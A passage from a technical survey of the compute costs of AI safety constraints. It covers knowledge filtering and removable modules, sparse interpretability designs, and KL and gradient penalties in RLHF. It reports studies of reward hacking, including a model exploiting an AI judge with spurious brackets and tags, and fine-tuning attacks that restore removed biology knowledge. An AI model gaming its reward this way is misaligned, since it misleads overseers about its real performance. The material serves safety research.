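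As a control, the researchers used earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. These checkpoints had about the same general loss as the final SGTM model, or slightly higher. Both come from late in training, when the learning rate had nearly finished falling, so the usual objection to mid-run checkpoints barely applies.

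When the researchers repeated the attack from these checkpoints, SGTM lost its small lead over the weak filter, and the two took about the same number of steps to recover. Its early advantage over the strict filter lasted roughly 100 steps instead of 150. SGTM's biology loss initially fell faster than the weak filter's before the two curves met, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. Recovery still took far longer than RMU's 50 steps, so general weakness doesn't explain most of SGTM's resistance. The control supports the claim that SGTM is about as robust as filtering, but not that it is more robust.

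The attack also shows why a compute penalty is a poor measure of protection. SGTM's biology loss is what the baseline would reach with 1% of its compute, but an attacker doesn't have to repeat the other 99%. The model had already learned English and a lot about other subjects, so the attacker only had to supply the biology. The 350 steps used about 180 million tokens in total, around 5% of the size of the Wikipedia dataset.

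### Slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 times

Rathi and Radford trained their models on educational web pages, aiming to slow learning on medical text while protecting the neighbouring subject of biology. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering slowed learning on medical text by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000.

In terms of model size, if compute grows with the square of model size, the largest model trained with document filtering predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. The largest model trained with token removal does about as well as an ordinary one with 22 million, a size that Rathi and Radford could reach only by extrapolation.

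A bigger slowdown could just mean that one filter removed more text. To check, Rathi and Radford varied how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered text. At equal medical loss, models trained with token filtering had lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering. This comparison reverses the usual match by holding forgetting equal and measuring what the model kept. It is good evidence that token filtering is more precise as well as more thorough.

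Loss on medical text may still make loss masking look more effective than it is, because masking acts directly on the loss for those tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in subjects outside biology and medicine. Scores at chance can't distinguish a 30-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one. But on free-form health questions, token filtering reduced the correctness of the answers at least tenfold, as judged by another language model, while document filtering reduced it less.

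The methods also differ much less in their resistance to a fine-tuning attack than in their slowdowns. To bring the largest models back to the baseline's medical loss, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens with document filtering as with RMU, 3 times as many with loss masking and 13 times as many with token removal. Token removal's slowdown is more than 200 times document filtering's, but the attack needed only about 9 times as many tokens with token removal as with document filtering.

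The size of the slowdown also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective. They also found that randomly flipping a small share of the classifier's labels made a good filter much worse. A less accurate classifier can still work if the developer sets it to remove far more text, but then the model learns less about everything else.

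### What filtering takes from a developer

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of how much compute filtering adds. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filters for biological-weapons knowledge. The filter searches each document for about 6,000 specialist terms and sends those with two or more, around 10% of the total, to a classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The classifier has 395 million parameters, so running it on every document would have added about 2% by the usual estimate. The word search takes little compute and avoids most of that 2%.

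The best filter reduced scores on WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of the WMDP test, to near chance without notably reducing unrelated knowledge. It used the word search alone for most of training and added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens. Using the word search alone throughout lowered WMDP-Bio scores a little more but also slightly lowered scores on MMLU, the general exam benchmark.

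The 1% covers running the filter but not the value of the text it discards. The word search alone removes about 10% of the training data, and EleutherAI was surprised at how little this hurt most benchmarks. By the formula Kaplan and colleagues fitted for limited datasets, losing 10% of the data raises loss by only about 1%. Many benchmarks would miss a change that small, so the result may be less surprising than it seems. A developer can replace what the filter removed only if it has enough spare text.

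In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed text by drawing on a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. This isolates the effect of the content but assumes that the developer has extra text. Accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction, measured against the unfiltered model's margin above chance. That margin was under 9 points, so the model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with.

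Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt, and neither loss nor an ordinary exam measures this ability. EleutherAI wrote questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested its models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract and close to the baseline with it. A filtered model with access to a search engine may therefore be much less ignorant than one would expect from its WMDP score.

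### One model with removable subjects

Filtering withholds knowledge from every user, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask about viruses. With SGTM, the developer could in principle keep two versions of the model, a restricted one from before the reserved weights are deleted and a public one from after. But the restricted version was also poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser variant of SGTM that let biology text change more of the shared weights. It lowered the penalty before deletion to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%. The slowdown on biology is desirable in the public version but not in the restricted one, so each version needs its own target.

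*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer. The rest of the model, the core, is always active. On virology text, for example, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, but in the main experiments the core learned from it only half of the time. On general text, the core learns, and a randomly chosen module sometimes joins in so that the core learns to work with or without it. Deleting a module after training removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject.

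The researchers used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. One GRAM run can produce a model with any of the 16 combinations of these subjects. They compared it with five filtered models, one trained on none of the four subjects and four trained on one each. GRAM produced all five versions with a fifth of the compute. The saving depends on how many versions the developer wants. A developer who wants a single public model and no restricted version should compare GRAM with one filtered run, and in that case it saves no compute.

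Because the modules add compute to some steps, Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training so that its total compute matched the baseline's. They measured results with a compute ratio based on several baseline runs (usually three) of the same size. They took about 100 loss readings during each run and fitted one curve through all of them. They also placed the baseline's final loss on the fitted curve instead of using its actual step count, so some of the error from comparing finished models with unfinished ones cancels out.

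#### A change in batching

One detail of the GRAM experiments shows how easily a baseline can create a cost or hide one. Large batches don't fit on a chip, so the training program processes them in pieces and adds up the gradients. In one setup, all the pieces of a batch contained the same category of text, and in the other, each batch mixed categories. At 200 million parameters, Roland and colleagues measured every model against an ordinary model trained with mixed batches. These are the ratios on the specialist text that the models were supposed to keep:

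| Model | Single-category batches | Mixed batches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| GRAM | 0.75 | 1.11 |

Almost all of GRAM's apparent slowdown in specialist learning comes from using single-category batches. With these batches, specialist learning slows by 25% in GRAM and by 24% in an ordinary model. Each figure is from one run, but the effect is large.

In the main scaling experiment, the baselines used mixed batches at every size, while GRAM used them only at 5 billion parameters. To compensate, the researchers showed the smaller GRAM models the specialist text three or four times as often. They kept the extra repetition at 5 billion parameters, and they think this is why GRAM's score on retained virology jumps at that size.

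#### Missing labels

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues treated unlabelled text as general text in the filtered run, and let every module learn from it in the GRAM run. With 400-million-parameter models, the compute ratio on the four removed subjects was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99, but that gap is far too small to explain the difference on the removed subjects. This agrees with the results for SGTM, where filtering did best when it caught every unwanted document but fell behind quickly when it missed some.

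#### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM, filtered and ordinary models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with one run each at the two largest sizes. General performance stayed close to the baseline's, while the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that a small model improves on virology mostly by learning ordinary English, which it can learn just as well from general text. A large baseline has the capacity to learn virology itself, so removing the virology text has a larger effect.

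In a summary of their work, Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the ratio falls. The 5-billion-parameter run used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the 50-million one, so even with a ratio of 0.1, it would have learned as much as a baseline with about 1,000 times the small run's compute. The ratio is the right measure of how much the method removed, but deciding whether a model is safe to release requires an absolute test of what it can still do.

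Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also notes that the tests measured next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks, and that Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model. It adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Why the slowdowns can't be ranked

Put side by side, the published slowdowns on removed text seem to favour token removal by an enormous margin:

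| Study | How it measured the baseline | Slowdown on removed text |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Curve fitted to four finished models | 20× for the weak filter, about 100× for SGTM |
| Rathi and Radford | Lines drawn between finished models | About 30× for document filtering, over 7,000× for token removal |
| Roland and colleagues | Curve fitted to checkpoints of baselines of the same size | 1.2× for filtering and 1.7× for GRAM, with half the labels missing |

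Some of the spread comes from how the baseline is measured. Using checkpoints instead of separately trained models changes the result when the slowdown is large, but hardly matters for ratios as mild as GRAM's.

The baseline's knowledge of the subject being removed matters much more. Each of GRAM's four subjects made up only 0.25% of the training tokens, compared with 3.7% for biology in the Wikipedia experiment, and medicine was common in Rathi and Radford's web pages. When a subject is rare, the baseline learns little about it beyond what it learns from general text, so removing the subject can't produce a large slowdown, however well the method works. Missing labels reduced GRAM's figure less than one might expect, since even with all the labels in place, its ratio at 200 million parameters was 0.69, a slowdown of only 1.4 times.

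Comparisons within each study are much more reliable than comparisons across studies, because the methods share a dataset and a baseline. SGTM produced more forgetting than the filters on Wikipedia, and token removal produced more than document filtering on web pages. These figures can't establish whether token removal would beat SGTM or GRAM. Testing that would require a single experiment with the same text, labelling errors and baseline, and with models matched on what they retained.

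## Constraints on architecture

Constraining a model's architecture, or how its parts connect and compute, can make its workings easier to understand. Filters and gradient masks limit a model's knowledge but leave its workings as hard to follow as before. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists early warning of unsafe or strategically misaligned behaviour among the reasons to make models easier to understand.

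An ordinary language model computes with neurons, units that each combine thousands of numbers into one. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns little from seeing one become active. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. The concepts then interfere with each other, but this does little harm because few are present at any one time, and the model can behave roughly like a much larger one. A design that prevents superposition therefore needs more neurons, and more compute, to reach the same loss.

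### Weight-sparse training

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. At each training step, the optimizer updates every weight, including those at zero. The program then keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix, by absolute size, and sets the rest to zero. A weight at zero can therefore return if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the share kept falls steadily until about halfway through the run (later for the largest, sparsest models). The sparsest models end with about 1 in 1,000 weights in use.

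To measure how readable the result is, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a search procedure deletes as many nodes as it can. A node is a neuron, or one of the channels through which a layer reads or writes. Deleted nodes are frozen at their average value, and the rest must still reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The remaining nodes and the connections between them form the circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights (edges) between its nodes.

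The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later layer copies the quote type to the end of the string. When the researchers deleted a task's circuit and left everything else in place, the model became much worse at the task.

The 16-fold reduction in circuit size comes from comparing a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Matching on loss seems reasonable because the same tokens were hard for both kinds of model. Their losses on individual tokens correlated about as well as those of two dense models trained from different random starts.

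### Why sparse models need so much compute

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, which is a compute penalty of 99% to 99.9%. On the invented loss curve from earlier, a constrained model with that penalty would finish a standard run at a loss between 4.2 and 5.2, while the baseline would reach 3.0 with the same compute.

It may seem odd that a model with so few weights needs so much compute. If only nonzero weights counted, a model with 1 in 1,000 nonzero would need about a thousandth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same width. But the chips perform the multiplications by zero as well. Gao and colleagues explain in an appendix why this is hard to avoid:

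- **Scattered weights.** An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on the units built for large, regular multiplications, and about 60 trillion on everything else. Nonzero weights in irregular positions don't fit the fast units. The slower ones become the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but the researchers didn't build their training around them.
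- **Dense gradients.** The program has to compute an update for every weight before it can decide which ones to keep. This is about a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training, so even perfect sparse code for the other two-thirds would make a training step at most three times cheaper.
- **A dense start.** Beginning with all the weights in use helps the final model substantially, but it leaves less of the run in which sparsity could save anything.

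Part of the penalty comes from the current method. For instance, many neurons in the sparse models end up unused, and better training might fix that. But Gao and colleagues think that sparse models can't match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to route each weight separately.

### The frontier plot

Gao and colleagues also plot each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size. Lower is better on both axes, and the frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both. How to interpret the plot depends on which count of weights is held fixed.

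Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed shrinks the circuits but raises the loss, so the models move along the frontier between circuit size and loss. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. The larger model has many more possible places for its nonzero weights, and each neuron has fewer connections.

In this second result, scaling up improves the frontier because the researcher uses more compute. Neither axis shows compute, so the improvement can seem to require nothing extra. Suppose two models each have 10 million nonzero weights, one out of 100 million total and the other out of 1 billion. They are the same size by nonzero weights, but with the current method the second needs about ten times as much compute per token.

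The plot helps with a weakness in the 16-fold figure. A dense model that needs only a hundredth of the compute to match a sparse one is probably much smaller, and a smaller model has to share its neurons among more concepts. Some of the difference in circuit size could come from width. But circuits also shrink when more weights are zero and the total number of weights stays fixed, so width can't be the whole explanation. A dense model as wide as the sparse one, stopped early at the same loss, would be a more direct control.

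Training a sparse model for longer is not a good way to close the gap in loss, because more tokens generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this limit and the extra compute as unsolved problems.

Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse training is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to pretrain special models "a terrible cost", which he accepts because the circuits are so clean. The team instead proposes building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 to learn what to look for in dense ones. It has also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with connecting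 layers that translate between the two. In either case the company would still deploy a dense model, so the sparse one would add to its research spending without weakening its product. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) avoids sparse training by extracting circuits from dense models.

### Doubts about circuit size

The 16-fold gain matters only to the extent that circuit size measures understanding. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, recognizing questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

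Drori then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason to expect the original model to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first. Drori pruned on sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other pronoun. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so pruning had found a shortcut that the model wasn't relying on.

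These results cast doubt on the pruning method, and Drori says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Most of the experiments also set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Still, comparing circuits at equal task loss favors any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, even if the full model gets them another way. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with a stricter pruning method to know how much of the 16-fold difference remains.

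Other work in 2026 has looked for evidence that doesn't depend on pruning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to write a short account of when a given weight matters, then checked the account on new text. This worked for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones. A longer version of the study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that one sparse and one dense model are a pair trained on the same stories. The other two, a sparse model of Python code and a general dense model called Pythia-70m, differ in much more than sparsity.

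*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) has a cleaner design. It trains one architecture of about 416 million parameters at five levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90% zeros, with three random starts at each level. The repeated runs make it possible to separate the effect of sparsity from ordinary variation between runs. However, a model with 90% zeros is still much less sparse than the sparsest models, which have 99.9%.

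### SoLU and the features it may have hidden

Some earlier designs seemed to make models more readable almost for free. For *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a team at Anthropic changed the activation function, the step that turns a neuron's input into its output:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to one, with nearly all of the total going to the largest values. When each value is multiplied by its share, a signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while a signal spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

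On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. A model half the size uses about half the compute on the same text, so the compute penalty was also roughly 30–50%. The team then added a normalization step that rescales the layer's output, which almost eliminated the penalty. With this step, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

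The baseline was an ordinary model of the same size with the same training settings. This comparison measures the slowdown well. It matched training steps, not compute, but SoLU added less than 1% to training time, so matching compute would have changed little. The settings came from earlier ordinary models and nobody had tuned them for SoLU, which if anything made SoLU look worse.

The benefit is less certain. Some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from, and judged within a minute or two whether a single idea explained the activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found such an idea for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. At the largest size, 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. They judged 60 neurons from each model, so the gap at 64 layers is about five neurons, which could easily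 be chance.

Elhage and colleagues also suspected that the normalization step had restored performance partly by allowing superposition again. SoLU shrinks a concept spread over many neurons, but normalization can scale it back up. The evaluators examined the neurons before normalization and looked only at strong activations, so they would have missed concepts hidden in weak ones. In a later note, the team became more pessimistic about the measure for this reason. The need to match an ordinary model's loss had led them to favour a version of SoLU whose drawbacks the interpretability test couldn't detect.

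*interpretability isn't free*, a reply on LessWrong, questions the requirement of equal loss. If superposition improves performance, a design that really removes it should perform worse, and the requirement would rule that design out. Elhage and colleagues insisted on equal loss because large models already cost millions of dollars to train, and they doubted that companies would spend millions more to get the same performance from a more interpretable model. They added, however, that a small drop in performance could be worth a large gain in interpretability.

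### Equal loss after long training

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, reported increasing the number of monosemantic neurons, which each respond to a single feature, without increasing loss. They trained very small networks to recover 512 features from a compressed input of 64 numbers. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. Starting each neuron with a negative bias, so that only strong inputs activate it, reliably produced networks with many monosemantic neurons.

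The comparison at equal final loss leaves out two kinds of compute. The first is training time. Jermyn and colleagues trained every network well past the point where its loss stopped falling, and when some features were rarer than others, monosemantic neurons kept appearing afterward. They suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss. Stopping as soon as the losses matched would have missed some of the benefit, and continuing would have used compute that a comparison of losses doesn't show.

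The second constraint is width. The negative bias lowered the loss slightly in networks with more neurons than features, but raised it slightly in networks with 256, 384 or 512 neurons. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but if it has far more features than neurons, giving each feature its own neuron would require a much wider model. The researchers tried to reduce the compute needed for wide layers by removing most of the connections at random, but dense layers did better with the same amount of compute. Weight-sparse transformers had the same problem three years later.

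### The compute equivalent of an autoencoder's errors

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a second network to describe what happens inside it. A sparse autoencoder takes the internal values at one layer, rewrites them as a short list of active features from a very large dictionary, then reconstructs the original values from that list. The reconstruction is never perfect. To see how much it misses, researchers run the model with the reconstructed values in place of the originals and measure the loss.

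In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the values at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The usual score compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from setting all the layer's values to zero, and by that score the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. But the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a 90% compute penalty.

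Both figures can be right because setting a whole layer's values to zero greatly increases the loss. Suppose a model's loss is 2.30 normally, 12.30 with the values at zero and 2.48 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the 10 nats lost by zeroing the values. On the invented loss curve, though, an ordinary model reaches 2.48 with about 13% of the compute it needs to reach 2.30. The researchers prefer the compute equivalent because even a very poor reconstruction can score well against a baseline of zeros.

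The 90% is better read as a measure of how much the explanation leaves out. It is not a slowdown in training, and a developer who uses the autoencoder only to inspect GPT-4 still has the full model. The figure covers a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, so replacing several layers at once would probably do more damage.

### Models designed to be interpretable

More recent designs claim that interpretability needs little or no extra compute, and their claims rest on quite different baselines.

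*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaces part of each transformer layer with a huge pool of simple neurons and activates only a few for each token. The paper compares this design with ordinary dense layers at four matched compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, with several model sizes at each. The new design predicted text better, so its compute penalty was negative. Its neurons omit the usual nonlinear step, which makes the calculation easier to analyse, and restoring that step made predictions worse.

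The experiments measured training compute and interpretability on different models. The compute comparison used models with up to 4 billion parameters, but the evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In that model, similar words tended to activate similar groups of neurons. FLOPs leave out the time chips spend fetching scattered neurons from memory, so the design could compare less favorably in chip-hours.

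*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea at a larger scale with Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model fills in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Steerling-8B passes its internal values through a concept module just before the output. The module splits each prediction into contributions from about 33,000 labelled concepts, a set of unlabelled ones and a remainder.

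To measure the slowdown, Madsen and colleagues trained small models of both types, with and without the concept module, on the same data. They used four compute budgets for each family and found the best model size at each budget. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed offset and no growing penalty. These are their fitted values:

| Model family | Exponent for loss | Estimated floor (nats) |
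|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 |

Taken literally, the table shows more than a fixed offset. The models with concepts improve faster with compute. Over a thousandfold increase, their loss would fall by an extra 7% (next-token) or 12% (diffusion). Their loss floors are also about 0.7 nats lower, as if the constraint removed errors that an ordinary model would make however much compute it had.

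A more likely explanation, which the researchers give for the exponents, is that the smallest constrained models did unusually badly, making the later improvement look steep. The list of concepts is the same length at every size, so the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. For the same reason, the constrained families had slightly higher compute budgets than the ordinary ones. The experiment is decent evidence that the penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, but an exponent and a floor don't give the compute ratio at 8 billion parameters.

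The small models predicted that the full-size model, Steerling-8B, would reach a loss of 2.61, but it reached 2.72. On the invented curve, a miss of 0.11 nats at a loss of 3.00 corresponds to a 44% compute penalty, so the forecast isn't precise enough to confirm that the module's own penalty is small.

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute, and find that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of theirs. This shows that an interpretable model can be useful. But the other models were trained on different data with different methods, and an ordinary model with Steerling-8B's budget might also have come within 10%. The missing baseline is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text without the concept module. The compute formula also leaves out the work of labelling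 more than a trillion tokens with concepts, although a developer could reuse the labels.

Their claim that interpretability improves with scale also needs a baseline. All four of their measures improved as compute increased, but one of them is how accurately the model identifies the concepts in a passage, which a more capable model would probably do better whatever its design. Testing how well the same concepts can be read from the ordinary models' internal values would show how much of that improvement comes from the design.

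## Constraints on the training objective

A developer can change a model's objective long after fixing its architecture, by adding a penalty to the reward or by training on examples of safe behaviour. Developers apply most of these constraints to a model that has already been pretrained, so researchers can also use the model from just before the constrained training as a baseline. They often do, although it has had less training than the constrained model.

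### The KL penalty and early stopping

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model (a network trained on people's choices between answers) scores a language model's answers, and training pushes the scores up. The reward model only approximates what people want. After a while, training finds answers that score well but that people would dislike, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty:

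training reward = r − β·log(π/π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer. β sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the current model's answers, is the KL distance, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

At matched steps the penalty can look very effective. Without it, the answers get better and then worse, while a strong enough penalty prevents the decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the runs by distance moved instead. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller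 reward models and tracked its gold score, which followed the curve

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and moving further lowers it.

When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the model's KL distance from its starting point. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a shorter distance, but an unpenalized run stopped there would have had the same gold score, so they call the penalty's effect "akin to early stopping". The penalized models were worse in one respect, because at equal distance they scored higher with the small reward model but no higher with the gold one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

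This kind of plot can detect a change that does more than stop training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length in those methods shifted the curve but didn't eliminate overoptimization.

Matching on KL distance has its own problems. Best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers, moves the model only about 10 nats even when n is 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs far more distance for the same improvement in score, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using KL distance to compare different optimization methods. It is also uncertain how well distance predicts what a model has forgotten. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that it predicts forgetting reliably, with an R² of 0.96 according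 to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or an R² of about 0.27.

### Later tests of the penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar setup but mislabelled a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human raters. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly reduced the final gold score. When they used the lowest score from five reward models, β = 0.01 was enough and there was no notable loss. This would be expected if a strong penalty mainly stops progress early, while a better reward signal lets the model improve for longer. The runs had equal numbers of steps, so the comparison leaves out the compute for training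 and running four extra reward models.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a more direct test. They compared the KL penalty with no penalty and with their own method, which penalizes large gradients to steer training away from solutions where a small change in the weights greatly changes the reward. On an instruction-following task, they stopped every run early according to its win rate on the training prompts. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 models, in per cent:

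| Task and source of reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
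| Maths, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Maths, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Maths, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The instruction-following figures are win rates against reference answers, and the maths figures are accuracies. On instruction-following, the KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 points. If the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping, that gap should be close to zero. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since the researchers searched for the best penalty strength and the unpenalized runs had no such setting. But the result is still good reason not to treat the 2022 finding as a general law.

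The last row is much weaker evidence for the penalty than it looks. Without a penalty, the model learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up tags, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Leaving the model untrained would therefore have closed about two-thirds of the gap to the KL-penalized model. When the reward came from fixed rules, which left less to exploit, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points.

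The gradient penalty also needs extra computation. In one experiment, it increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. But generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so a whole training step was only about 1% longer, and matching compute would hardly have changed the comparison.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results both at fixed times and at each method's best point. The method first trains the model briefly on clean data and records the main directions in which its weights move, then restricts updates during reinforcement learning to those directions. The task was maths with a loophole in the prompt, and the researchers measured true performance with the loophole removed.

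| Method | Best score during training | After 1 pass through the data | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training, an existing method | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Restricted updates, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted updates, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two passes, the constraint gives a score advantage of more than 0.5. If each run stops at its best point, the advantage is only 0.02 to 0.04, and the existing method does as well as the version with one direction. With at most 1,498 test problems, each score is uncertain by about 0.025, so this smaller advantage may be partly chance.

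The constraint is still useful. A developer has to know the true score to stop at the best point, and the researchers in this experiment could measure it only because they knew about the loophole. A developer who doesn't know about the loophole sees the reward rising and has no reason to stop, so a method that stays near its peak without supervision is valuable even if its peak is barely higher. The KL penalty has a similar use. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't fix the reward.

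### Early stopping in adversarial training

Research on image classifiers had already run into this problem. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each training image, then trains the classifier on the altered image. The objective is

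minimize over θ: Σ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and δ for a change within a fixed size limit.

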